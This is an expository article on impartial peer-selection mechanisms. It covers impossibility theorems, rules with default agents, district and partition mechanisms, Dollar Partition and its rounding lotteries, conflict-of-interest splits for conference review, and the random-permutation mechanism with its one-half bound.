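Alon and colleagues proved that no deterministic impartial mechanism that always selects exactly k agents can guarantee a positive fraction of the maximum possible number of nominations, for any k smaller than the number of agents. To guarantee some positive fraction, it is enough that at least one winner has a nomination whenever anybody has one. The impossibility holds even when there is only one loser, where a rule fails this requirement only if exactly one agent has nominations and the rule names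 that agent as the loser.

Choosing a single loser resembles the television show *Survivor*, whose contestants vote one another out. Suppose instead that each contestant may name one other whom they trust, or nobody, and a fixed rule then picks the person to eliminate. If the rule never eliminates a contestant who is the only one named, in some situation a contestant can avoid elimination by lying about whom they trust.

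An example with three agents and two prizes shows how the rule fails. Suppose Carla gets no prize when nobody nominates anybody. Consider the cases where Carla abstains and Ann and Ben each either nominate her or abstain.

| Who nominates Carla | Ann | Ben | Carla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | wins | wins | loses |
| Ann only | wins | loses | wins |
| Ben only | loses | wins | wins |
| Ann and Ben | loses | loses | wins |

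If only Ann nominates Carla, Ann still wins, because her own report cannot change her result. Carla must also win, as the only agent with a nomination, so Ben loses. By the same reasoning, Ann loses if only Ben nominates Carla. Now suppose both nominate her. Ben still loses, because only his own report differs from the case where Ann alone nominates Carla. Ann still loses too, because only her own report differs from the case where Ben alone does. Carla therefore gets one prize, and the rule cannot give the other to anyone.

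For larger groups, Alon and colleagues count wins instead of tracing them. If there are n agents and k prizes, with k smaller than n, at least one agent, Z, must lose when everyone abstains. The argument uses only the sets of ballots in which Z abstains and each of the other n − 1 agents either nominates Z or abstains. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sets, since each of the n − 1 agents has two choices.

Z must win in every star that has at least one arrow, because nobody else has a nomination. So Z wins in all but one of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ stars, and 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 is odd.

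Let Ann be any agent other than Z. Each star in which she nominates Z pairs with the star that is identical except that she abstains. By impartiality, she wins in both or in neither. Every agent except Z therefore wins in an even number of stars.

The win counts include one odd number and several even ones, so their total is odd. But the rule awards exactly k prizes in each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ stars, so the total must be k × 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is even. This contradiction shows that no such rule can exist. In the three-agent table, the rule had to award eight prizes across the four rows but could award only seven.

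The last step fails if the rule may sometimes withhold a prize, and with two or more prizes the theorem no longer holds for such rules. If the rule must award every prize, the theorem holds even when each ballot is limited to one name, since nobody in these stars nominates more than one agent.

*Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* (Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) considers the case where agents may nominate as many others as they like. It proves that for every deterministic impartial rule that selects at most one agent, there is a case where some agent is nominated by everybody else and the rule selects either nobody or an agent with no nominations. Failures are therefore not limited to the odd cases used to prove the theorem, in which one agent has a few nominations and the others have none, and which a prize committee could live with.

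Their proof for rules without chance also relies on a count. Suppose the agents are arranged in tiers, and each nominates everyone else in its own tier and in the tiers above. Every agent in the top tier is then nominated by all the others, and only an agent alone in the bottom tier can have no nominations. Now suppose an impartial rule always picks someone with a nomination. If the winner shares a tier, it can stop nominating its tier-mates, which puts it in a new tier just above them. If it is alone in a tier, it can start nominating the agents in the tier just below, which puts it in their tier. Only the winner's ballot has changed, so it still wins, and repeating the procedure restores the original arrangement. The arrangements therefore come in pairs, so their number is even. But reversing the order of the tiers also pairs each arrangement with a different one, except the arrangement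 with a single tier, so the number must be odd (it is 13 with three agents). This contradiction shows that an impartial rule without chance must sometimes pick an agent with no nominations, even though another agent is nominated by everyone else.

The *additive gap* is the difference in nominations between the most nominated agent and the one selected. With free ballots, the smallest gap that a deterministic impartial rule can guarantee is n − 1, the same as if it never awarded the prize.

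### When everyone must name someone

Alon and colleagues' proof starts from the case in which everyone abstains. Forbidding abstentions removes that starting point, and the theorem no longer holds in the single-nomination setting. The organisers can choose Ann in advance and give the prize to whomever she names. This rule is impartial because Ann can never win and nobody else's ballot counts, and the winner always has at least one nomination.

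That is a poor rule, because Ann's nominee may have one nomination while a colleague has n − 1. Holzman and Moulin proved that something of the kind is unavoidable. They considered two modest requirements:

- *Positive unanimity*: an agent whom everyone else nominates wins.
- *Negative unanimity*: an agent whom nobody nominates does not win.

No impartial rule that always awards the prize satisfies both negative and positive unanimity. If a rule violates negative unanimity, its winner may have no nominations. If it violates positive unanimity, someone with n − 1 nominations can lose, and the winner then has at most one nomination, from that loser. So 1/(n − 1) is the largest fraction of the highest nomination count that a deterministic impartial rule that always awards the prize can guarantee its winner.

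This theorem is harder to prove than that of Alon and colleagues, because the ballots allow less freedom. Holzman and Moulin first turn the supposed rule into a lottery. If a deterministic rule had all three properties, the organisers could shuffle the agents' names at random before applying it. The shuffled rule would treat all agents alike and would still have the three properties. So it is enough to show that no even-handed lottery has them. Holzman and Moulin's proof for four agents, A to D, uses these four sets of ballots:

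| | A names | B names | C names | D names | Chances of A, B, C, D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | B | C | D | A | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| Tie | C | C | A | A | ½, 0, ½, 0 |
| Link | B | C | A | A | ½, ¼, ¼, 0 |
| Landslide | B | A | A | A | ¾, ¼, 0, 0 |

In the Ring everybody is in the same position, so each agent has a chance of one quarter. In the Tie, nobody nominates B or D, so they cannot win, and A and C are in mirror-image positions, so each has a chance of one half. The Link differs from the Ring only in C's ballot, so C's chance is still one quarter. It differs from the Tie only in A's ballot, so A's chance is still one half. D has no nominations and cannot win, which leaves B with one quarter. The Landslide differs from the Link only in B's ballot, so B's chance is still one quarter and A's is three quarters. But everyone else nominates A in the Landslide, so positive unanimity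 requires A's chance to be 1.

For n agents, the same method gives the unanimous favourite a chance of exactly (n − 1)/n. Random dictatorship gives the same chance, since it fails to choose the favourite only when it draws the favourite's own ballot. An even-handed lottery therefore rarely fails in a large group. A deterministic rule cannot reduce failure to a small probability, so in some case it must get the result plainly wrong.

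Alon and colleagues' theorem applies to any number of prizes but requires that agents be allowed to abstain. Holzman and Moulin's theorem does not require this but applies only to a single prize.

### Signed ballots

Holzman and Moulin proved that a deterministic impartial rule always picks the same winner if ballots are anonymous and it uses only the vote totals. Under a deterministic impartial rule, votes can therefore affect the outcome only if agents sign their ballots, which is awkward if people fear offending a colleague.

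Moulin described a way round this by restricting whom each agent may name. The rule orders the agents by seniority, lets each nominate someone more senior, and gives the prize to the most junior person with a nomination. You can only nominate someone above you, and only a nomination for someone below you could take the prize from you, so the rule is impartial and works with unsigned slips. But the most junior agent can never win, and the most senior has nobody to nominate. Holzman and Moulin worked out a family of such rules but did not pursue it because the restrictions were too lopsided for most uses.

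### Rules with a default agent

With signed ballots, Holzman and Moulin could come close to ordinary plurality voting. In their rule, *plurality with default*, the organisers name one agent in advance as the *default agent* and ignore that agent's ballot. They then compare agents two at a time, ignoring the ballots of the two being compared. An agent who strictly beats every other in these comparisons wins the prize. If nobody does, the default agent wins.

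The rule is impartial because no agent can affect a comparison in which it takes part. Unlike a rule that sets a separate bar for each agent, it never produces more than one winner. Ann and Ben share a single comparison, so they cannot both beat each other, and at most one agent can beat all the others.

Suppose there are five agents and Eve is the default. Ann nominates Ben, Ben nominates Ann, Carla nominates Ben and Dan nominates Ann. Ann and Ben have two nominations each. To compare them, the organisers ignore Ann's and Ben's nominations of each other, which leaves one for Ann (from Dan) and one for Ben (from Carla). They tie, so Eve wins, although nobody nominated her.

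Now suppose Carla names Eve instead of Ben. Leaving out Ann and Ben's votes for each other, Ann still has Dan's vote and Ben has none, so Ann beats Ben. She also beats Eve by two nominations to one, and she beats Carla and Dan, who have none. Carla's vote for Ben had kept Ann from winning. Without it, Ann wins the prize, and Eve has lost it by gaining a nomination.

A vote that hurts the agent it names gives even a well-meaning voter a reason to misreport. If Carla's favourite is Eve, she helps Eve more by naming Ben than by naming Eve. The rule also ignores the default's opinion, and it can select a default without any support.

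The idea carries over to ballots with several names. *Impartial selection with prior information* (2021) adapts it as "approval voting with default", which gives the prize to a predetermined agent if there is a tie. According to Olckers and Walsh, the model assumes that the designer knows how likely each agent is to nominate each other agent. This knowledge helps the designer choose a default whom many people would have nominated anyway, which makes a default win much less embarrassing. But Cembrano and colleagues observe of predictions in general that a deterministic rule for free ballots that relies on a forecast still has no positive guarantee if the forecast is wrong.

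Under *majority with default*, an extra nomination can no longer hurt the agent who receives it. An agent other than the default wins only with more than half of the ballots that count, which are all except the default's; otherwise the default wins. Only one agent can have a majority, and nobody can nominate themselves, so no agent's ballot affects its own result. However, the default wins more often. In both versions of the five-agent example, Ann has two of the four ballots that count, which is not a majority, so Eve wins. Moulin's talk called the default "the incumbent", and the rule does resemble a title that the holder keeps unless a challenger wins a majority. That may be acceptable for a chair or a champion, but it is odd for a best-paper award.

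If the default has no nominations, a rival can have up to half the group's nominations and still lose, so in a group of 100 the additive gap can reach 50.

*Majority with default-maker* guarantees that the winner has at least one nomination. One agent, the default-maker, nominates someone to be the default winner, and the organisers ignore that nominee's ballot. Any other agent except the default-maker wins if at least half of all agents nominate them. If nobody does, the default wins, with at least the default-maker's nomination. Suppose Eve is the default-maker in the original five-agent example and nominates Dan. Neither Ann nor Ben has the three nominations required, so Dan wins with one.

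The default-maker, Eve, can never win, even if everyone else names her. Naming someone as the default cancels that person's ballot, so if Eve could win, she could keep or lose her majority by choosing whose ballot to cancel.

Holzman and Moulin's theorem explains why these rules each have one fault or the other. Consider an impartial rule that lets every agent win in some case and never lets a nomination hurt the nominee. If Ann wins in some case, the others can switch their nominations to her one by one and she will still win, so she wins when everyone else names her. The rule therefore satisfies positive unanimity, and by the theorem it must sometimes choose a winner whom no one nominated. A rule that avoids this without excluding anyone must sometimes let a nomination hurt the nominee. For five or more agents, Holzman and Moulin constructed a rule that excludes nobody and never chooses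 an unsupported winner, but one of its agents can win only if two particular colleagues name somebody else.

### Voting by districts

The default and the default-maker have very unequal roles. To share influence more evenly, Holzman and Moulin divide the agents into districts. The method needs at least seven agents, with at least four in the default's district and at least three in each of the others. Agents may nominate anyone, inside or outside their district.

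The organisers first look in each district for a local winner, an agent nominated by a majority of the district's members. They ignore the default's ballot at this stage. If there is one local winner, that agent wins the prize. If there are several, the agents who are not local winners decide between them, using the nominations they have already made, and a fixed order of the districts breaks ties. If there is no local winner, the default wins.

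For example, let Ann, Ben, Carla and Dan form one district, with Ann as the default, and let Eve, Fay and Gus form another. Ben and Dan name Carla, while Ann, Eve and Gus name Fay. Carla and Fay name each other. Carla and Fay win their districts, and the other five then choose Fay by three votes to two. Carla could not have prevented this, because her ballot cannot change the local result in either district and does not count in the final, where she is a candidate. Ann's ballot counts in the final but not in the local round, where she might have used it to stop anyone from winning locally and so keep the prize for herself.

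Each agent can now affect whether each of the others wins, an extra nomination never hurts, and any agent can win on merit. The districts may also be natural groups, such as the fields in a scientific prize that Holzman and Moulin suggest, where each field first puts forward a strong candidate. The remaining fault is that the default agent can still win without support if no district agrees on anyone.

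With many small districts, there is very likely to be at least one local winner if the agents submit rankings, because every ranking contains a favourite within the agent's own district. Moulin showed that even if everyone ranks the others at random, the chance of at least one local winner approaches certainty as the number of agents grows and the districts stay small. In a district of three, random rankings produce a local winner three times out of four, so the chance that ten such districts produce no local winner is below one in a million. A local winner is less certain with single nominations, since agents may cast their one vote outside their district.

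In the worst case, the method can also reject a candidate whom nearly everyone nominates, because it shares influence among districts. With 100 agents in ten districts of ten, a candidate could be nominated by all 90 agents outside its district and five of its nine colleagues inside it. It would have 95 nominations but would not be a local winner, which requires six local nominations. The other districts would have no local winners either, because all their members nominated this candidate, so the default would win. Majority with default would have given the candidate the prize.

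Moulin reported in *Impartial Peer Evaluation* that with four or fewer agents, an impartial rule cannot satisfy positive unanimity while also ensuring that an extra vote never hurts a nominee and that every agent's ballot has some effect. With five or more agents, some impartial rules do all three.

### Lowering the bar

Majority with default leaves a gap of up to half the group because its threshold is so high. A lower threshold would let more agents qualify, and then one qualifier could knock out another by changing its own vote. In the work that established the limit for free ballots, Cembrano and colleagues lowered the threshold for the single-nomination setting. Their rule deletes the ballots of the leading agents one at a time, starting with the agent who has the most nominations and recounting after each deletion. It stops when every agent still at or above the lower of two thresholds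 has had its ballot deleted. The agent with the most remaining nominations then wins if it reaches the higher threshold, and otherwise nobody does. The ballots must be deleted in order, because deleting them all at once would let an agent influence which other ballots count. The two thresholds must also be far enough apart that nobody who reaches the higher one can affect who falls below the lower one.

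With 100 agents, thresholds of 10 and 16 meet the condition and keep the gap to at most 24 nominations. The gap grows with the square root of the number of agents, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the group as the group gets larger. To ensure that somebody always wins, the organisers can add a default agent and ignore its ballot, which adds at most one nomination to the gap. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) proves that this step keeps any such rule impartial.

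The deterministic rules for single nominations thus perform much better than their worst-case ratio suggests when the leading agent has many nominations. If the leading agent has 80 of 100 nominations, the deletion rule with a default picks a winner with at least 55, but if the leading agent has 15, the rule may pick a default with none.

Chance can still be necessary when rules are judged by their average result instead of their worst. In *Simple Allocation with Correlated Types*, Niemeyer and Preusser (2023) studied the best way to allocate an object when the right recipient depends on what the agents know about one another. They found that deterministic mechanisms are not enough in general, even when truth-telling must be a dominant strategy for every agent.

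## How does splitting the agents into groups restore honesty?

In the four-agent example, C could take B's place because the scores C gave counted when the organisers compared the two. The *partition mechanism* prevents this by judging each group of agents only by reports from outside the group. Holzman and Moulin's districts are also groups, but their members judge colleagues in their own district.

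Alon and colleagues proposed the following version for k places and m groups:

1. Put each agent in one of the m groups at random.
2. Give every group k/m places. If that is not a whole number, round it down and draw at random which groups get one of the places left over.
3. In each group, choose the agents with the highest totals, counting only reports from other groups and breaking ties in a fixed order.
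4. If a group has fewer members than places, choose them all and draw the missing winners at random from the agents not yet chosen.

An agent's report counts only toward ranking agents in other groups, so it cannot change the ranking within the agent's own group. The draw sets the groups and the number of winners in each without using any reports, so the agent also cannot change how many members of its group win.

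The argument holds for any split, so the rule would still be impartial if the organisers used the same one every year. But the rule could perform very badly, because all the nominations might be between members of the same group, and then none would count. Drawing the groups at random makes that unlikely whatever the nominations are.

### The four agents again

Suppose the organisers divide the four agents into two random pairs, with one winner from each. (Alon and colleagues' draw can also produce unequal groups, which would complicate the example.) There are three possible splits:

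| Pairs | Totals from the other pair | Winners | Winners' full scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, C and B, D | A 18, C 12; B 15, D 7 | A, B | 48 |
| A, D and B, C | A 17, D 8; B 14, C 13 | A, B | 48 |
| A, B and C, D | A 17, B 15; C 15, D 9 | A, C | 46 |

Top-k selection with honest scores would choose A and B, who have 48 points between them. The partition mechanism chooses them in two splits out of three and averages 47.3 points. In the third split, B loses to A, and C beats the much weaker D, although B's full score is higher than C's. C wins one time in three whatever score it gives B. If it gives B a 5 instead of an 8, nothing changes in any of the three rows.

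### A guarantee of one quarter

With one prize and two groups, step 2 amounts to tossing a coin to decide which group supplies the winner, while the other group judges. Let Z be an agent with the most nominations, d. Each of Z's nominators is in the other group with probability one half, so if Z's group is chosen to supply the winner, on average d/2 of Z's nominations count. The winner then has at least as many counted nominations as Z, and so at least d/2 nominations on average. Z's group is chosen half the time, so the overall average is at least d/4, and the mechanism is ¼-optimal.

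Alon and colleagues prove the same guarantee for any number of places. On average, half of the nominations for the k ideal winners cross from one group to the other and so count. The group with fewer ideal winners has room for all of them. The other group has k/2 places on average for at most k ideal winners, so it can keep at least half of their counted nominations. The chosen winners therefore have, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the ideal winners.

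The guarantee for one prize is tight. Suppose Ann nominates Ben and nobody else nominates anyone. Ben needs the coin to favour his group and Ann to be in the other one. If she is in his group, he ties with its other members on zero and loses if he comes last in the tie-break. His chance is one quarter, plus a tiny amount for the rare draw that leaves a group empty. Fischer and Klimm proved that a single nomination is the only case this bad for the two-group mechanism. If ten agents nominate Ben and nobody else has a nomination, he almost always wins when the coin favours his group, so his chance is just under one half.

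With one prize, using more groups makes the worst case worse. With three groups, Ann's nomination would count two times in three instead of one in two, but the draw would pick Ben's group only one time in three. His chance of winning would be 2/9, and with four groups it would be 3/16.

### Juries and dictators

The two groups need not be the same size. Olckers and Walsh describe random dictatorship as the extreme case, in which the judging group has a single member. A jury is a slightly larger judging group. A small jury may not represent the opinion of the whole group, while a large one excludes many good candidates from winning.

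Suppose 60 of 100 agents name Ann and the other 40 name 40 different people. A random dictator chooses Ann 60 per cent of the time. A random jury of nine leaves Ann eligible 91 per cent of the time and almost always chooses her when it does. A jury of 50 always chooses her when she is eligible, but half the time she is on the jury and can't win. The best jury size depends on how concentrated the nominations are, which the organisers don't know in advance.

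The dictator has one advantage over larger juries: the ballots can be anonymous. The organisers can put unsigned slips in a box and draw one, since no slip names its own author. With a larger jury, they need to know who the jurors are, so the ballots must be signed. Olckers and Walsh report a theorem that Mackenzie proved in 2015 for the single-nomination setting: drawing one slip, with equal chances for all, is the only impartial rule that never chooses an agent without nominations and never depends on who cast which ballot.

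### Why the loss shrinks with more places

When there are many places, every group supplies winners, so the organisers no longer have to take a chance on one group. Some loss remains because the mechanism ignores nominations within groups, which are about 1/m of the total, and because some groups have more of the best agents than places.

Using more groups reduces the first loss and increases the second. On average k/m of the ideal winners land in each group, but the actual number typically varies by about √(k/m), which is a fraction √(m/k) of the group's places. The two losses are about equal when 1/m = √(m/k), or m³ = k. Alon and colleagues therefore use about ∛k groups and prove that the guaranteed fraction falls short of 1 by at most a constant times 1/∛k.

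With 1,000 places, for example, there would be ten groups with 100 places each. The mechanism would ignore a tenth of the nominations, and a typical group would contain between 90 and 110 of the ideal winners. In a group with 110, ten of them would miss out. Halving the loss takes eight times as many places. For a committee of five, the bound adds little to the guarantee of one quarter.

### When the best agents share a group

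All these guarantees are averages over the draw, and a particular draw can still go badly. If the best agent in each of two equal groups wins a place, the two strongest candidates share a group almost half the time when there are many agents, and one of them then loses.

Aziz and colleagues give an example in which 18 agents compete for six places. Agents 1 to 6 form the first group, 7 to 12 the second and 13 to 18 the third. Everybody in the second and third groups supports agents 1, 2, 3 and 4. Those in the first group divide their support among agents 7 to 12, with slightly more for 7 and 8. If each group gets two places, the winners are 1, 2, 7, 8, 13 and 14. Agents 13 and 14 win without any support, while 3 and 4 lose.

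Using the reports to balance the groups would let an agent's report influence who its rivals are, so the mechanism would no longer be impartial. Finding the most balanced split is also computationally intractable in general.

Aziz and colleagues keep the groups but use the reports to set how many places each group gets. Their mechanism, *Dollar Partition*, adapts a rule by de Clippel and colleagues for dividing a sum of money. Each agent reviews only agents outside its own group, and the organisers divide one point among those agents in proportion to the scores it gave them. A group that receives a third of all the points has a quota of a third of the places, which go to its members with the most points.

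In the example, the first group receives the points of the 12 agents in the other two groups, so its quota is 12/18 of the six places, or four. The second group receives the remaining six points and has a quota of two. The third group receives no points, so it gets no places. The winners are now 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8, the six agents with the most support.

An agent can shift places from one rival group to another, but it cannot affect its own group's quota, because none of its point can go there. The organisers must also make sure that every agent gives away a full point. Otherwise, if they shared out the places in proportion to the points cast, an agent could raise its own group's share by holding back its point and shrinking the total. Aziz and colleagues therefore treat a blank report, or one that gives every rival zero, as an equal division of the point.

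This arrangement needs at least three groups. With two, every agent must give its point to the other group, so two equal groups always get half the places each and the reports don't affect the split. With three equal groups, no group can have a quota of more than two thirds of the places, because its own members give out a third of the points and can't give them to their own group. If all six of the best agents had been in the first group, two of them would still have lost.

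Quotas based on reports can also let weak agents win. One outstanding agent may attract so many points that its group earns three places, two of which go to weak colleagues. Still, in simulations modelled on a US grant competition, Aziz and colleagues found that these quotas chose slightly more of the best agents than fixed quotas did.

### Rounding without creating a new incentive

Quotas are rarely whole numbers. Suppose five groups share eight places, with quotas of 1.1, 2.1, 1.3, 1.7 and 1.8. Rounding every quota up would be impartial, because agents cannot affect their own group's quota, but it would produce 11 winners. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, note that the original Dollar Partition of 2016 could choose more than k agents.

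Parliaments often allocate seats by rounding every quota down and giving the remaining seats to the parties with the largest fractions. Here that would bring back the incentive to lie. If 30 agents in three groups compete for five places, the quotas might be 1.6, 1.7 and 1.7. The second and third groups have the larger fractions, so each gets two places and the first group gets one. Each agent's point adds a sixth of a place to a group's quota. If a member of the first group moves a point from the second group to the third, the quotas become 1.6, 1.53 and 1.87. The first group then gets two places and the second gets one.

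Another method is a raffle, in which the organisers draw winners one at a time with chances proportional to their points and ignore repeats. This is impartial for one place but not for two. Suppose five agents compete for two places, and A, B and C each hold a third of the points. C has given half a point each to A and B. C's chance is one third on the first draw and one third on the second, or two thirds overall. If C gives the whole point to A instead, C's own points stay the same, but its chance rises to 69 per cent. A is now more likely to win first, and removing A's larger pile leaves C with a bigger share of what remains. Aziz and colleagues point out that other impartial rules for a single prize also stop being impartial when the organisers run them several times.

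They also prove that no deterministic rounding method can be impartial and always fill exactly k places. Under an impartial method, the number of places a group gets can depend only on its own quota, because its members can shift points among the other groups. Suppose there are three groups and three places. For each group, the method must round a quota of 1.5 to either one place or two, so it must round it the same way for at least two groups. If those two have quotas of 1.5 and the third has 0, the method awards either two places or four instead of three.

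*Exact Dollar Partition*, which Aziz and colleagues published in 2019, rounds the quotas by lottery. Each group's chance of rounding up equals the fraction in its quota, so a group with a quota of 1.3 gets two places 30 per cent of the time and one place otherwise. The lottery must also fill exactly eight places every time. Rounding all five quotas down uses six places, so exactly two groups must round up in every draw. This lottery meets both conditions:

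| Groups that round up | Places for groups 1 to 5 | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 2, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 and 5 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 | 0.6 |

To construct it, the organisers start with the two groups that have the smallest fractions, groups 1 and 2, and give them a 0.1 chance of rounding up together, which is the full share of each. Groups 3 and 4 also get a chance of 0.1 as a pair, because group 5 may round down only 20 per cent of the time and has already used half of that. Group 5 then rounds up in every remaining case, with group 3 for the 0.2 that group 3 still needs and with group 4 for the remaining 0.6. The procedure never needs more outcomes than there are groups.

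A member of group 3 can change which other groups round up, but its own group's chance stays at 30 per cent. This makes the mechanism honest only on average, a weaker guarantee than the plain partition mechanism offers. For any fixed result of the lottery, the rounding is a deterministic method that fills exactly k places, and no such method is impartial. The organisers should therefore draw the lottery only after all the reports are in.

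Both mechanisms also protect against some collusion. Members of the same group cannot help one another even if they coordinate their reports, because all their points go to agents in other groups. Aziz and colleagues suggest putting agents who might collude in the same group.

### Conferences, co-authors and conflicts of interest

The models so far give every agent one entry, but at a scientific conference a reviewer may have several papers under review, and a paper may have several authors who all review. If the organisers put two co-authors in different groups, one of them will help judge the group that contains their joint paper. This difficulty matters in practice because *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), on peer review under a flood of submissions, still lists partition mechanisms as a defence for conferences whose reviewers are also competitors.

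Xu and colleagues draw a graph with a dot for every reviewer and every paper, and a line wherever a reviewer has a conflict of interest with a paper, such as authorship, a shared institution or a former student. The graph falls into separate clusters, and the organisers put each whole cluster on one of two sides, so no line crosses between the sides. Reviewers then review only papers from the opposite side, where they have no conflicts.

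The sides must be reasonably balanced. If each paper needs three reviews and each reviewer takes at most six papers, each side needs at least half as many reviewers as the other side has papers. The method, which Xu and colleagues call Divide-and-Rank, then ranks each side's papers separately and merges the two rankings by giving each side fixed positions in the final ranking. If the sides have equal numbers of papers, these positions alternate between them.

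Xu and colleagues examined whether real conferences can be split this way, using the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine learning conference with 489 submissions from 1,417 authors. Counting only authorship as a conflict, they found 253 clusters. The largest contained 133 papers and 371 authors, and the second largest only 20 papers, so a balanced split was possible. But people who write papers together tend to know the same subject, so the best reviewers for those 133 papers were probably in the same cluster. Excusing the 50 authors with the most papers from reviewing, 3.5 per cent of the total, cut the largest cluster to 18 papers. The conference was small by current standards, and counting shared institutions as conflicts would join many clusters, so a large conference today might have to excuse more people.

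Splitting the agents still makes reviewers' expertise a poorer match for the papers they review. On data from the 2018 conference, the average match between reviewers and papers fell by about 11 per cent. In *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022) prove that a random split into halves keeps at least half of the best possible match on average.

Merging the rankings is the other weak point, because no reviewer has compared papers from the two sides. Xu and colleagues prove that if quality is unrelated to the clusters, misplacements become small relative to the number of papers as the conference grows. For 1,000 papers in two equal sides, their formula gives 95 per cent confidence that no paper is more than about 290 places out of position. The bound is loose, and a paper in the middle of the ranking would typically move by only a dozen places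 or so. But quality may well be related to the clusters. If several strong laboratories collaborate and their papers land on one side, those papers compete with one another for half of the top positions.

Within these limits, the final ranking respects broad agreement. If every reviewer ranks the papers they read from one set above the others they read, the merged ranking also places a paper from that set above a paper outside it, provided some reviewer compared the two. Xu and colleagues conjecture that no impartial method can guarantee this if chains of shared reviewers connect all the papers, but they have proved it only for a small case with three reviewers. If the conjecture is right, an impartial conference has to give up either direct comparisons between the two sides or this guarantee.

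### Overlapping groups instead of chance

A single fixed split has no worst-case guarantee, but several overlapping splits can have one if the organisers may leave some places empty. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg, 2023) presents a mechanism in which every agent competes in two contests, with entirely different rivals in each. The mechanism involves no randomness and works with scores as well as nominations.

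Nine agents competing for six places can be arranged in a three-by-three grid, with one winner chosen from each row and each column. In the row contests, an agent's total is the sum of its scores from agents outside its row. In the column contests, it is the sum of its scores from the other two agents in its row, who are not competing in that column. Every score therefore counts exactly once, and never in a contest that involves the agent who gave it. An agent may win both its contests, so there can be as few as three winners.

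An agent who loses both contests loses each to an agent with at least as high a counted total, so the two winners' combined score is at least as high as its own full score. The grid divides into three diagonals, wrapping round at the edges, each with one agent from every row and every column. Agents on the same diagonal never meet in a contest, so the winners' combined score is at least as high as that of the whole diagonal. The six highest-scoring agents are spread over the three diagonals, so one diagonal must have at least a third of their combined score. The mechanism is therefore ⅓-optimal.

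In general, Cembrano and colleagues guarantee a fraction of roughly k/(2n), where k is the number of places and n the number of agents, when k is at least twice the square root of n. With 100 agents, that is a tenth for 20 places and a quarter for 50. A random split into two groups fills every place and guarantees a quarter in both cases, but this guarantee holds only on average over the draw.

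## How does a random order improve on a split?

When Ann's nomination of Ben is the only one, a random split into two groups gives him the prize only about one time in four. A random order of all the agents does better. If a nomination counts whenever the nominator comes before the nominee, Ann's nomination counts half the time.

Fischer and Klimm arrived at the random order by increasing the number of groups. In their version, the organisers take k random groups one at a time, and everyone in the earlier groups helps to judge the next one. Ann is in an earlier group than Ben with probability (k − 1)/2k, which is 1/4 for two groups, 3/8 for four and 9/20 for ten, and Fischer and Klimm proved that the mechanism guarantees this fraction. More groups help here, whereas they hurt in Alon and colleagues' version, where a draw picks the one group that supplies the winner. When there are so many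 groups that no two agents share one, the groups become an order. This is the *permutation mechanism*:

1. Put the agents in random order. The first agent is the candidate, with a count of zero.
2. Take the next agent and add up its nominations from earlier agents, leaving out any nomination from the candidate.
3. If this number is at least as high as the candidate's count, the newcomer becomes the candidate. Its count is now all its nominations from earlier agents, including any from the agent it has just replaced.
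4. Otherwise, the candidate stays and its count does not change.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the order ends. The last candidate wins.

The mechanism is impartial because an agent's nominations count only once that agent can no longer win. An agent who loses a comparison never gets another, and the organisers don't need to look at the ballot of an agent still waiting its turn. If Ann is the current candidate and her nomination of Ben counted when the two are compared, she could protect her place by leaving him off her ballot, so step 2 ignores that nomination. Once Ben has replaced her, she can no longer win, so step 3 adds it back.

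The guarantee depends on step 3. Suppose there are three agents and the only nomination is Ann's, for Ben. In the order Ann, Ben, Carla, Ben replaces Ann and has a count of one, so Carla cannot replace him. If Ann's nomination were not counted, his count would be zero and Carla would win. His chance of winning over all orders would then fall from one half to one third.

This reasoning works for any order, so the mechanism is strategyproof for every draw, not only on average. The organisers could even announce the order before anyone votes, but the last agent would then know that their ballot never counts. The first agent can never win, because the second always has at least zero nominations, which is enough to displace the first. Ballots also have to be signed, and Fischer and Klimm left open whether another mechanism could match the guarantee with more anonymity.

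### Six orders for three people

In the office from the first section, Ann nominates Ben and Carla, and Ben nominates Carla. Suppose Carla nominates Ann. Carla then has two nominations, and Ann and Ben have one each. With three people, the second always replaces the first, so the result depends on how the second and third compare:

| Order | Second person's count as candidate | Third person's count, without the candidate's nomination | Winner |
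| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann, Ben, Carla | 1 | 1 | Carla |
| Ann, Carla, Ben | 1 | 1 | Ben |
| Ben, Ann, Carla | 0 | 1 | Carla |
| Ben, Carla, Ann | 1 | 0 | Carla |
| Carla, Ann, Ben | 1 | 0 | Ann |
| Carla, Ben, Ann | 0 | 1 | Ann |

Carla wins half the time, Ann a third and Ben a sixth, so the winner has 1.5 nominations on average, out of a possible two. Drawing a name from a hat would average 1.33, and the two-group partition mechanism with random tie-breaks would average 1.4. The differences are small because the group is small.

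Under top-k selection, Carla would halve her chance of winning by honestly naming Ben. With a random order, her chance is one half whomever she names, because her ballot affects the result only in the two orders where she comes first, and she cannot win in those. If she names Ben, he wins in both. He and Carla then have two nominations each, and each wins half the time, while Ann never wins.

### Why one half is the limit

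The example in which Ann and Ben nominate each other defeats rules without chance, and it also limits lotteries. One of the two, say Ben, wins with probability at most one half. Because the lottery is impartial, that probability stays the same if he withdraws his nomination. Ben is then the only agent with a nomination, so the winner has at most half a nomination on average, when the best possible is one. Alon and colleagues used this argument to show that no impartial mechanism for one prize can guarantee more than half the best possible number of nominations on average.

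Bousquet, Norin and Vetta (2014), in *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection*, gave a short proof that the permutation mechanism reaches this limit. The proof uses the fact that no agent has more nominations from earlier agents than the winner has. Suppose an agent has j nominations from earlier agents. When its turn comes, at least j − 1 of them count, because at most one comes from the candidate. If the agent becomes the candidate, its count is j. Otherwise, the candidate's count was higher than j − 1, so it was at least j. The count never falls when a new candidate takes over, so the final winner has at least j nominations from earlier agents.

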